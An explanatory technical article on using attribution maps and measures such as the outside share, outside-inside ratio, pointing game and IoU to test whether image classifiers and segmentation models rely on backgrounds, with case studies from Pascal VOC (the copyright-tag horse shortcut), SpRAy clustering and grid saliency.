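# Using attribution maps to measure whether vision models rely on the background instead of the labelled object

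## How the share of attribution outside an object is computed

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and scores each label on a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train it on photographs whose labels do not specify which pixels show the animal. If most of the cows in these photographs stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as a cow does, and the classifier can learn to use either or both. Researchers call a link between a feature and a label a spurious correlation if it holds in the training data but not in general.

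An attribution map, or heatmap, scores each pixel or patch of an image by how much it contributed to a given output of the model. The share of attribution outside the labelled object is the sum of the scores outside the object's outline divided by the sum of all scores. A high share may indicate that the model relies on the background, meaning everything in the image other than the object. The result depends a good deal on which attribution method produced the map, how tightly the outline fits, and how negative scores are handled.

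### Why accuracy can hide the problem

Vision models can sometimes identify an object from its background alone. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut the objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and used software to fill the holes with plausible scenery. Six representative models named the missing object in an average of 13.3% of the 1,137 empty scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Their wrong answers were not random either, since about a quarter fell among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

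The opposite edit, which kept the object and replaced the background with plain black, plain white or noise, lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. So the models mostly use the object, and the surroundings help. Using the surroundings is not a defect in itself, since they can help identify an unclear object. For example, a grey smudge above a runway is probably an aeroplane.

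A model that relies on the background can fail when the usual link between object and surroundings breaks, but an ordinary test may not include such cases, because test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird's habitat. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard network on it and measured 93.6% accuracy overall, but 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they left the mismatched birds out of training, overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and accuracy on the worst combination fell to 33.4%. The failure is visible only because the test images include mismatched birds, which would be missing from a test set with the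 same gap as that training set.

The same thing happens with features from much larger training runs. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on training models jointly on images and text, tests SigLIP, a common method of that kind. A simple classifier built on SigLIP features scored 96.44% on the original photographs and 78.35% when each object was placed on a background from a randomly chosen class. With backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, it scored 89.41%, so about 7 of the 18 lost points came from the swap itself and about 11 from the misleading backgrounds.

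Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than background reliance. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy and a hard set to probe CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. But they traced a similarly small share of the errors in each set to the background (6.23% and 7.26%), and most of the others to confusion between similar species. They also found correct answers that relied on the background, such as a water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the water around it. Accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, so they used an attribution map.

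### How attribution methods work

An attribution method takes an image, a trained model and one of the model's outputs, usually the score of the predicted class, and returns a number for every pixel or patch. In most methods, positive numbers mean evidence for the class and negative numbers mean evidence against it. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele sort the methods into those that send a signal backwards through the network, those that weight the network's internal activations, and those that change the image and measure how the output changes.

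The plain gradient, the oldest of the backward methods, scores pixel $i$ by $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $x_i$ the pixel's value. This measures how fast the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributed. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. The pixel scores then add up to the difference between the model's output on the real image and on the baseline.

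Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some visual feature. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the weighted channels together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The resulting map is blurry and can easily extend past the edge of an object.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the basic form that Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, set out, neuron $j$ holds an amount of relevance $R_j$ and passes part of it to each neuron $i$ in the layer below:

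$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ during the forward pass, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions. If $j$ has 8 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The basic rule conserves relevance, so the pixel scores sum to the model's output. The fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and $z_j$ approaches zero. Practical versions therefore either add a small constant to the denominator, which loses some relevance, or count only the positive contributions.

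Masking methods such as occlusion and RISE need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. RISE does much the same with many random masks. The method of Agarwal and colleagues does need access, because it groups similar patches and blocks one group at a time from the model's attention. It records the resulting fall in similarity between image and label.

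Shapley methods attribute a model's output to image regions using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each region's attribution is the average change in the output when that region is added to every possible combination of the others. An image has far too many combinations to try, so Kernel SHAP estimates the average from a sample of masked images, while GradientSHAP approximates it with gradients.

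These methods disagree, sometimes by a lot, even on the same network and images. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested ten of them on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. The floor in every scene is the same grey, so the background holds no information about the answer. LRP, Integrated Gradients and a close relative of LRP put less than 10% of their attribution on the background, while each of the other methods averaged at least 27%.

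The outside share depends on the attribution method's settings as well as on the model and the method. When the question was about one object, Integrated Gradients put 71% of its attribution on that object with an average colour as the baseline and 27% with a black image.

### Masks, boxes and automatic outlines

The computation also requires the object's location. An object mask is a grid the size of the image, with ones at the object's pixels and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves the object, and multiplying it by one minus the mask leaves the background. Drawing masks by hand is slow, so many datasets include only bounding boxes, which are upright rectangles that fit tightly around each object.

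A box always includes some background, and how much depends on the object's shape and pose. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an aeroplane at take-off, whose box contains a lot of sky because the aeroplane is thin and at an angle. If the model uses that sky, a box-based measure counts the attribution on the sky as attribution on the aeroplane. *Score-CAM* (2019) evaluated its maps with boxes but notes that segmentation masks should be more accurate.

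Software can now draw the object outlines. Agarwal and colleagues obtained their masks from GroundedSAM, a tool that segments an object from its name. Roder and Schweighofer discuss SAM 3, a recent general-purpose segmentation model, but warn that it may do poorly on industrial or scientific images unlike its training data. They instead trained a small segmenter, for which 287 hand-labelled images were enough on Waterbirds. Any mistake in an automatic mask affects the outside share. If the mask misses a wing or tail, for example, attribution on that part is counted as background.

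Even with a perfect mask, attribution just outside the object's border is little evidence of a shortcut. A model may recognise an object by its outline, and the contrast that forms the outline lies partly in the pixels just beyond it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, widened each annotated region by 15 pixels when they scored maps. They did this to be fair to methods that produce coarse maps, but such a margin also keeps attribution to the outline from being counted as outside the object.

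The share of attribution outside the mask is harder to interpret for medical scans. A clinician outlines the diseased tissue to mark where the evidence should be, so signs of the disease elsewhere in the scan would count as background.

### The measures

Write $R(p)$ for the attribution at pixel $p$, $M$ for the set of object pixels, and $R^+(p)=\max(R(p),0)$ for the positive part. The outside share is

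$$S=\frac{\sum_{p\notin M}R^+(p)}{\sum_{p}R^+(p)}$$

The share of attribution outside the object, $S$, includes only positive scores. It runs from 0, when all positive attribution is on the object, to 1, when none is. Most papers instead report the complement, $1-S$, which Arras and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy and *Score-CAM* calls the energy-based pointing game.

The outside share depends partly on the object's size. If a map spread its attribution evenly over the image, its outside share would equal the background's share of the area, which is 0.95 for an object that fills a twentieth of the image and 0.50 for one that fills half. *Score-CAM* excluded images in which the object took up more than half the area, where a low outside share is easier to get. It is better to report the even-spread value next to the measured one. Researchers studying heart ultrasound have gone further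 and measured the chance level with random maps.

Bach and colleagues, who applied their measure to the Pascal VOC photographs, built the correction for size into the formula. Their outside-inside ratio compares the average attribution of a background pixel with that of an object pixel:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{out}}}R(p)}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R(p)}$$

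$P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the pixels outside and inside the box. A map with equal attribution at every pixel gives a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the object, and the ratio has no upper limit. The accompanying text refers to positive relevance, but the formula as printed sums the raw scores, so positive and negative attribution cancel within each region. The ratio can then be negative, or become very large if the scores inside the box sum to almost zero.

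If one uses positive scores only, the ratio and the share contain the same information once the object's size is known. With $a$ for the fraction of the image that the object covers,

$$\mu=\frac{S}{1-S}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The pointing game is much cruder. Zhang and colleagues take the highest-scoring pixel of each map, count a hit if it lies on the object and a miss if not, and report hits divided by hits plus misses. Negative scores have no effect unless the map shows absolute values, in which case a strongly negative pixel can have the highest score. Large objects make the game nearly trivial, and photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. On one standard set of photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%. On a harder subset, where the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and there was at least one distractor, it scored 42.6%. Because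 only one pixel counts, the game also cannot detect that a model relies heavily on the background if it relies slightly more on the object.

Intersection-over-union (IoU) first turns the map into a region by keeping the pixels above some threshold. With $A$ for that region,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

The threshold is set by convention. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes a common method that keeps everything above 20% of the map's maximum and draws a box round the largest connected piece. Thresholding removes the negative scores and all differences among the pixels that pass. A region that covered the whole image would have an IoU of $a$, so this measure also favours large objects. Arras and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that IoU favours maps that fill the object. A model that recognises a dog entirely from its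 face would get a low IoU despite using no background. An overlap score avoids this by dividing the intersection by $|A|$ alone.

The score a map would get by chance depends on object size, so raw scores from datasets with different object sizes are not directly comparable. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) scored maps from eleven networks by rank accuracy, which is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on an object of $K$ pixels. Scores were 0.29 to 0.46 on pet photographs and 0.01 to 0.03 on chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, although the networks detected the condition fairly well. Random maps would score about 0.297 on the pet photographs and 0.014 on the X-rays, because the masks cover 29.7% and 1.4% of the average image. Relative to chance, the best X-ray result (about 2.4 times)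 is better than the best pet result (about 1.5 times). Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the X-ray networks may use cues outside the marked tissue, and also that slight misplacement lowers the score heavily when masks are this small, and scores this close to chance are consistent with both explanations.

To keep the negative scores, the same paper proposes dual-polarity precision, which is the average of the fraction of positive attribution inside the mask and the fraction of negative attribution outside it. A random signed map scores 0.5 for any object size, because a larger object raises the first fraction by as much as it lowers the second. In practice, the scores differed very little. With Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, every network scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on every dataset.

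### A worked example

For example, in an image of 10,000 pixels, the labelled object might cover 2,000 pixels and receive 60 of the map's 100 units of positive attribution. The outside share is then 40/100, or 0.40. Attribution spread evenly over the image would give 0.80, so the object receives far more than its area would predict. The average is 40/8,000 = 0.005 units per background pixel and 60/2,000 = 0.03 per object pixel, so the ratio of background to object attribution per pixel is about 0.17.

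Now suppose the object has only a 3,000-pixel box instead of a mask, and the 1,000 background pixels inside the box hold 10 units of attribution.

| | Mask | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels counted as object | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Positive attribution inside | 60 | 70 |
| Outside share | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Outside share of an even map | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Per-pixel ratio | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The model and the map have not changed, but the share has fallen, which would suggest less use of the background, and the ratio has risen, which would suggest slightly more. The share fell because 10 units of attribution moved from outside to inside. The ratio rose because the strip between object and box has 0.01 units per pixel, which is more than the rest of the background but much less than the object. Counting the strip as inside therefore lowers both averages, the inside one by more. This has little effect on comparisons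 between two models on the same boxes, but it means that figures from masks and figures from boxes are not comparable.

Negative scores can change the result just as much. If the map in the mask example also holds 50 units of negative attribution, 30 on the background and 20 on the object, the outside share as defined above stays at 0.40. If the software takes absolute values first, as it does when it squares the scores of the three colour channels before adding them, the share becomes 70/150, or 0.47. If it sums raw scores, the background has a net 10 of the 50 units, and the share is 0.20.

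Suppose the object covers 2,000 pixels, and 1,000 pixels pass the threshold, 800 of them on the object. The intersection is 800 pixels and the union is 2,200, so the IoU is 0.36, while the overlap score is 0.80. The pointing game would give a hit or a miss, depending on where the brightest pixel fell.

### What a high outside share can support

Readers may conclude from a high share of attribution outside the object that the map highlights the background, that the model relies on the background, or that this reliance is harmful. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

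The claim about the map is settled by the arithmetic, given a method, a mask and a rule for signs.

An attribution map can be wrong, so showing that the model relies on the background requires more evidence than the map alone. Rao and colleagues demonstrated this by placing four photographs in a grid but passing each one through the network separately, with its own output, so that no photograph could influence another's score. Some attribution methods still marked regions in the other photographs when explaining the score of one.

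Much of the literature on these measures uses them to evaluate attribution methods, assuming that the model relies on the object. Studies of background reliance use the same measures to evaluate the model, assuming that the attribution method is faithful, meaning that its map reflects what the model uses. A high share of attribution outside the object therefore cannot show by itself whether the model relies on the background or the map is unfaithful.

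Here, a model relies on the background if removing or altering the background changes its output. Testing this requires editing the image, and edits have side effects. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds and, as a control, pasted each object back onto its own photograph. A classifier passed the control if this pasting changed its number of correct answers out of 800 by no more than 8. Of the 20 classifiers reserved for the measurement, 18 passed on one set of images and 14 on another. Without the control, the larger changes in the other classifiers would have looked like an effect of the background.

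Whether relying on the background does harm depends on which backgrounds the model will be used on. In a separate group of 20 classifiers, Li compared accuracy on each pasted scene with accuracy on the same objects against flat grey. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 51 percentage points in front of buildings and by 4 in front of clouds. Accuracy on dogs fell by at most about 2 points on any of the eight backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell in all 35 of their models as the background became less related to the object. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related. Accuracy rose instead for a minority of backgrounds, which were more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature.

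## Pascal VOC photographs: boats, horses and a copyright tag

Bach and colleagues introduced the outside-inside ratio in 2015 to compare how much two image classifiers of very different designs relied on context. They used Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object and a box around each object. The study is now best known for a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The researchers discovered this by looking at heatmaps, and the ratio for the horse class does not indicate it.

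### The two classifiers

One of the models was a Fisher vector classifier, a type that was among the strongest before neural networks replaced it. It takes a grey-scale copy of the photograph, at most 480 pixels on a side, and describes the edges in tens of thousands of small overlapping patches. It then compares each patch with 256 typical patterns learned from the training photographs. The Fisher vector is a long list of numbers that records how the patches differ, on average, from those patterns. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

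The program computes one such list for the whole photograph and one for each of seven parts (three strips and four quarters). A class can therefore have different weights for the same pattern at the top and bottom of the photograph.

The other model was a neural network that had already learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Bach and colleagues trained it further on 115,300 crops of Pascal VOC photographs from 2012. They chose not to use the bounding boxes to crop around the objects, so that the network could also learn from context.

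Both models score each photograph separately for every class, since one photograph can show several objects. Average precision measures how well a class's scores rank the photographs, and is 100% if every photograph with the object scores higher than every photograph without it. Across the 20 classes, the Fisher model averaged 59.99% and the network 72.12%. The gap was much smaller for some classes, such as boats (70.88% against 77.20%) and horses (80.45% against 81.60%). Judged by average precision alone, the two models recognise horses about equally well.

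The researchers had to extend LRP to get heatmaps for the Fisher model. The extended method splits the class score among the entries of the Fisher vector, then each entry's part among the patches that contributed to it, and finally each patch's part evenly among its pixels. They also checked that the heatmaps were related to the model's decisions. When they replaced patch descriptions with random ones, starting with the patches of highest attribution, the class score fell faster than when they replaced them in random order. This fairly weak test shows that the maps rank patches better than chance, but not that they assign the right amount of attribution to the background.

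### Which classes had high ratios

The table gives the ratio of background to object attribution per pixel for some of the 20 classes, next to average precision.

| Class | Precision, Fisher | Precision, network | Ratio, Fisher | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
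| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Bach and colleagues attribute the highest Fisher ratios to strong links between objects and their surroundings. Boats nearly always appear with water and aeroplanes with sky. Chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants also have high ratios, because they appear together in living rooms. Bicycles, cars and motorbikes have low ratios. The proposed reason is that all three appear in streets, so a street does little to help the model tell them apart.

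The paper concludes that the Fisher model generally uses more context than the network. The Fisher model's mean ratio is higher, but boat, aeroplane and bird account for about three quarters of the difference. The network's ratio is higher on 8 of the 20 classes, including chair, sofa, person and car. The indoor classes seem hard for both models to separate, since a picture labelled "chair" often also contains a table and a sofa.

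Even when the ratio is well below 1, much of the attribution can fall on the background, because the background is usually larger than the object. If the box covers 30% of a photograph and all scores are positive, the Fisher model's mean ratio of 0.43 means that half of the attribution falls outside the box.

### Boats and water

In the Fisher model's heatmaps for boats, most of the positive attribution lies on the water below the boat. Bach and colleagues also averaged each model's heatmaps over many boat photographs. The Fisher model's average was concentrated at the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is, while the network's average was concentrated in the middle, where the boat usually is.

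Four years later, largely the same group re-examined both models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). They found that in the Fisher model, the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the label "boat". Sails and hulls below the horizon got negative scores, apparently because they hid the water. So did a person standing in front of the water, although people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. The researchers suspect this happens partly because the model uses separate Fisher vectors for parts of the image, which makes it easy to learn a rule such as "water at the bottom".

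The negative scores also raise the ratio if the formula sums raw scores, as the published version does, because negative attribution on the boat lowers the average inside the box. The boat class's 1.08 may therefore reflect both positive attribution on the water and negative attribution on anything in front of it.

If the Fisher model relies on water to recognise boats, it should fail on a boat that is out of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both models on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher model scored the image strongly against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the outline of the wreck still provided positive evidence for "boat" in the network. One unusual photograph is a weak test, and a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in more than its surroundings. But the result is consistent with the heatmaps and the ratio, which also suggest that the Fisher model relies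 on water.

### The tag in the horse photographs

For one photograph of a horse, the Fisher model's heatmap had almost all its positive attribution in the bottom-left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online collection, had similar tags. The benchmark had been widely used for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tags. They were in both the training and test photographs, so learning to detect them raised the Fisher model's test score and accounts for part of its 80.45%.

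Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that heatmaps highlight watermarks whether or not the model has learned to use them, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from editing the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the Fisher model from recognising the horse but barely changed the network's output. When shown a sports car placed on a green meadow, the Fisher model correctly rejected the label "horse", but it accepted the label once the tag was added.

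Lapuschkin and colleagues present these edits as examples and do not report how often the prediction flipped. But they also compare test photographs with and without tags. The Fisher model found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the network's results differed little between the two. This comparison covers the whole class, but tagged and untagged photographs might differ in other ways, a possibility the edits rule out. Together, the edits and the comparison make a good case that the Fisher model relied on the tag.

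Despite all this, the Fisher model's ratio for horses is only 0.40, which is eighth among the 20 classes and slightly below the mean of 0.43. Comparing the Fisher model with the network doesn't single out horses either, because the difference between the two models on horses (0.12) is the same as the difference between their means. In the 2019 paper, the researchers plot the ratios against average precision and treat only aeroplane and boat as outliers for the Fisher model. They do say that the horse model puts relatively little attribution on the horses and refer the reader to the ratios, but the ratio for horses does not stand out.

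One reason is that the tag is small, and the ratio averages over the whole background. Suppose a photograph of 10,000 pixels has a 3,000-pixel box around the horse. The box holds 50 units of positive attribution, a 100-pixel tag holds 30, and the rest of the background holds 20. The average pixel in the tag then has 18 times as much attribution as the average pixel in the box. The ratio is still only 0.43, the same as if the 50 units outside the box were spread evenly over grass and sky.

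The other reason is that the class figure averages over photographs, and four fifths of them have no tag. If the ratio were 0.30 on the untagged photographs and 0.80 on the tagged ones, the class average would be 0.40. Plotting each photograph's ratio would have been more likely to show the tagged ones as a separate group.

The 2019 paper instead counts only pixels with positive scores, inside and outside the box. This should help with small artefacts, at least where the rest of the background scores zero or below, because those pixels no longer dilute the average. The change doesn't address the problem of averaging over photographs.

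### Sheep recognised by their wool

For the sheep class, by contrast, the Fisher model's ratio is 0.25, among the lowest of the 20 classes, which would normally suggest the model recognises the animal and not the field around it. But its average precision is only 49.58%, compared with 74.04% for the network. Bach and colleagues looked at the heatmaps to find out why.

In the two sheep photographs the researchers show, the Fisher model's attribution lies on the texture of the wool and does not follow the animal's shape. Some of it also falls on the context, where the grass gets positive scores and a human face gets negative ones. The network's attribution lies mostly along the sheep's outline. They suggest that the wool is hard to make out in the network's lower-resolution input (227 pixels on a side), and that the network therefore had to learn the shape instead.

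Wool is inside the box, so attribution on wool counts as attribution on the sheep. The ratio measures only where the attribution is, and cannot distinguish a model that recognises sheep from one that recognises wool. A model that recognises wool might miss a freshly shorn sheep or mistake a thick jumper for a sheep. Nobody tested this, and with only two photographs and no edited images, the evidence for the wool is weaker than the evidence for the tag. Whether or not the model relies on wool, a low ratio rules out heavy use of the background, provided the heatmap is faithful and the box is tight, but it does not show that the model recognises the object in the way its developers intended.

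### Whether the comparison is fair

Even Pascal VOC's fairly tight bounding boxes include some sky and water. This probably makes the Fisher model's ratios for aeroplanes and boats too low, so the model may rely on sky and water even more than the ratios suggest.

Bach and colleagues measured three networks on ImageNet and found higher ratios than on Pascal VOC. They put this down to the ImageNet boxes, many of which they found covered much less of the object than those in Pascal VOC, so that attribution on the rest of the object counted as context. It is therefore safer to compare networks on the same boxes. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate of the three, had the lowest ratios.

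The two Pascal VOC models were also trained on very different data. The Fisher model was trained only on the 2007 training photographs, a small collection with few examples of some classes. The network was trained first on ImageNet and then on Pascal VOC photographs from a different year. ImageNet is far larger and covers many of the same objects in more detail. It has "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish horse) where Pascal VOC has just "horse", and it has several breeds of cat.

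In 2015 the researchers explained the network's focus on objects mainly by its depth, its accuracy and the many classes it had learned together. The 2019 paper gives much more weight to ImageNet. It argues that a network that already has good features for horses has little need to learn a new feature for a tag. This seems plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require training a network of the same design only on the 2007 photographs, or giving a Fisher model access to ImageNet.

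The heatmaps themselves came from different versions of LRP. For the network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=2R_j\cdot\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\;-\;R_j\cdot\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums over all the inputs of $j$. Suppose a neuron has 3 units of relevance and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −1. The basic rule gives them 3, 1 and −1 units, while this rule gives them 4.5, 1.5 and −3. Both total 3, but this rule produces more positive and more negative attribution.

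For the Fisher model, Bach and colleagues used the basic rule with a large constant of 100 in the denominator, because its maps did best in tests that replaced patches. The last step spreads each patch's attribution evenly over an area up to about 40 pixels wide, so the maps are blurrier than the network's and attribution can spill over the edge of a box in either direction. This would raise the ratio somewhat for a model that mostly uses the object, even if no background were involved.

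Because of all these differences, a gap between the two models as small as the one for dining tables (0.49 against 0.50) is meaningless, and the 0.12 difference between their mean ratios is hard to interpret. Comparisons between classes within one model are more reliable, because the training set and the propagation rule are the same. The settings alone are unlikely to explain why the Fisher model's ratio is 1.08 for boats and 0.17 for cars.

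### Grouping heatmaps to find shortcuts

Somebody found the tag by looking closely at the right heatmap, which is impractical for thousands of photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups without needing bounding boxes. The "Clever Hans" in their paper's title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy is meant to find models that get the right answer in a similar way.

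SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every photograph of a class and shrinks it to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It then links each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it. Let $W$ be the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with the number of links of each heatmap. The method examines

$$L=D-W$$

The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal exactly zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links to one another, so some eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a sudden jump to larger ones indicates how many groups there are. The researchers used a normalised version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each group to see what they have in common.

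The analysis sorted the Fisher model's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. In one, the attribution was on the horse and its rider. Another consisted of pictures with hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. The tag produced the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, because shrinking the heatmaps puts the tag in a different place in each. Neither the photographs themselves nor the network's heatmaps split up in this way. When the researchers ranked all 20 classes by how clearly the Fisher heatmaps separated into groups, horse came first and boat second, whereas horse had ranked eighth by the ratio.

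SpRAy works well here because the tag is always in about the same place. If a watermark moved from picture to picture, the heatmaps would have little in common and might not form a group. SpRAy could also miss a shortcut that the model uses on every photograph of a class, since there would be only one group. Any group it does find is only a hint, and somebody still has to work out what it means.

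Both models found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, which doesn't necessarily mean that both rely on the hurdles. In the heatmaps, only the Fisher model's attribution is on the hurdles, while the network's is on the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network does better on these pictures because they show horses from the front in mid-jump, a pose that tends to occur with hurdles. Editing the hurdles out would test more directly whether each model relies on them.

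The researchers already knew about the tag when they developed SpRAy, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. The network's ratio for aeroplanes is 0.09, the lowest of all 40 figures for the two models, but SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane photographs in which the attribution was on the top and bottom edges. The network needs square input, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. Nobody had noticed this when going through the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

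To confirm this, they made the photographs square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue strips lowered it less than strips of a random colour. In photographs without an aeroplane, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides.

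## Street scenes: which surroundings a segmentation model needs

The two Pascal VOC models gave each class one score for the whole photograph. A semantic segmentation model scores every class at every pixel and labels each pixel with the highest-scoring class. For a street scene, the result is a map of which pixels are road, car, pedestrian and so on.

A segmentation model's output shows which pixels it labelled "cow", but not whether the label depended on the cow or on the grass around it. Even so, researchers have studied explanations for segmentation much less than for classification. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, suggest that this is partly because the output already outlines the objects, so an explanation may seem unnecessary.

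### Choosing which outputs to explain

An attribution method explains one number. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class, but a segmentation model that sorts the pixels of a 500 by 500 image into 20 classes produces five million scores. A researcher can explain the score at one pixel, the total score over one object, or the total score over every pixel with a given label. In a picture of one cow in a field and another on a road, these choices may give quite different maps.

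*Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to segmentation by adding up a class's scores over the chosen pixels and using the gradient of the total. According to *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023), this fails when the chosen pixels are only one region of a larger segmentation. Because Grad-CAM applies one weight per channel across the whole image, a map for a cow in a field can also highlight a cow on the road. *Seg-XRes-CAM* instead weights each position in a channel separately.

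Grad-CAM also requires choosing a layer. In a classifier, the last convolutional layer holds a summary of the image and leads directly to the output. Many segmentation networks shrink the image to a coarse summary and then enlarge it again, and Hasany and colleagues point out that no single layer in these networks does both. They consider the most common choice, the layer with the summary, hard to justify.

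### How grid saliency works

In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) edited the image, so they didn't have to choose a layer. Their method looks for the smallest part of an object's surroundings that the model needs to give the object the same label as in the original image.

The method starts with an object and the class the model gave it. It keeps the object's pixels and replaces everything else with a plain colour, which usually lowers the class's score on the object. It then restores as little of the surroundings as possible to recover the score.

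In symbols, let $x$ be the image, $a$ the plain colour and $M$ the object mask. The map $K$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel blank and 1 restores it fully. The edited image is

$$x_K=M\circ x+(1-M)\circ\big(K\circ x+(1-K)\circ a\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $f_c(x)_p$ for the score of class $c$ at pixel $p$, grid saliency searches for the map that minimises

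$$\lambda\,\lVert K\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\max\big(f_c(x)_p-f_c(x_K)_p,\;0\big)$$

The first term is the size of the restored area multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which sets how heavily that area is penalized. The second is the average remaining shortfall in score across the object's pixels.

For example, suppose the surroundings form a grid of 16 cells, and the penalty for a map is 0.05 per restored cell plus the drop in the model's average score on the object. The score is 0.95 in the full image and 0.55 with everything except the object blank, so an empty map has a penalty of 0.40. If restoring four cells brings the score back to 0.93, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. Restoring all 16 cells gives a penalty of 0.80. The four-cell map has the lowest penalty of the three, so those four cells are the context that the model needs.

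The best map can also be empty. If the score with blank surroundings were 0.93, restoring even one whole cell would add a penalty larger than any possible gain in score. Hoyer and colleagues treat an empty map as a valid result, meaning that the object is enough by itself. In their street scenes, large, clearly visible cars and pedestrians typically had empty maps.

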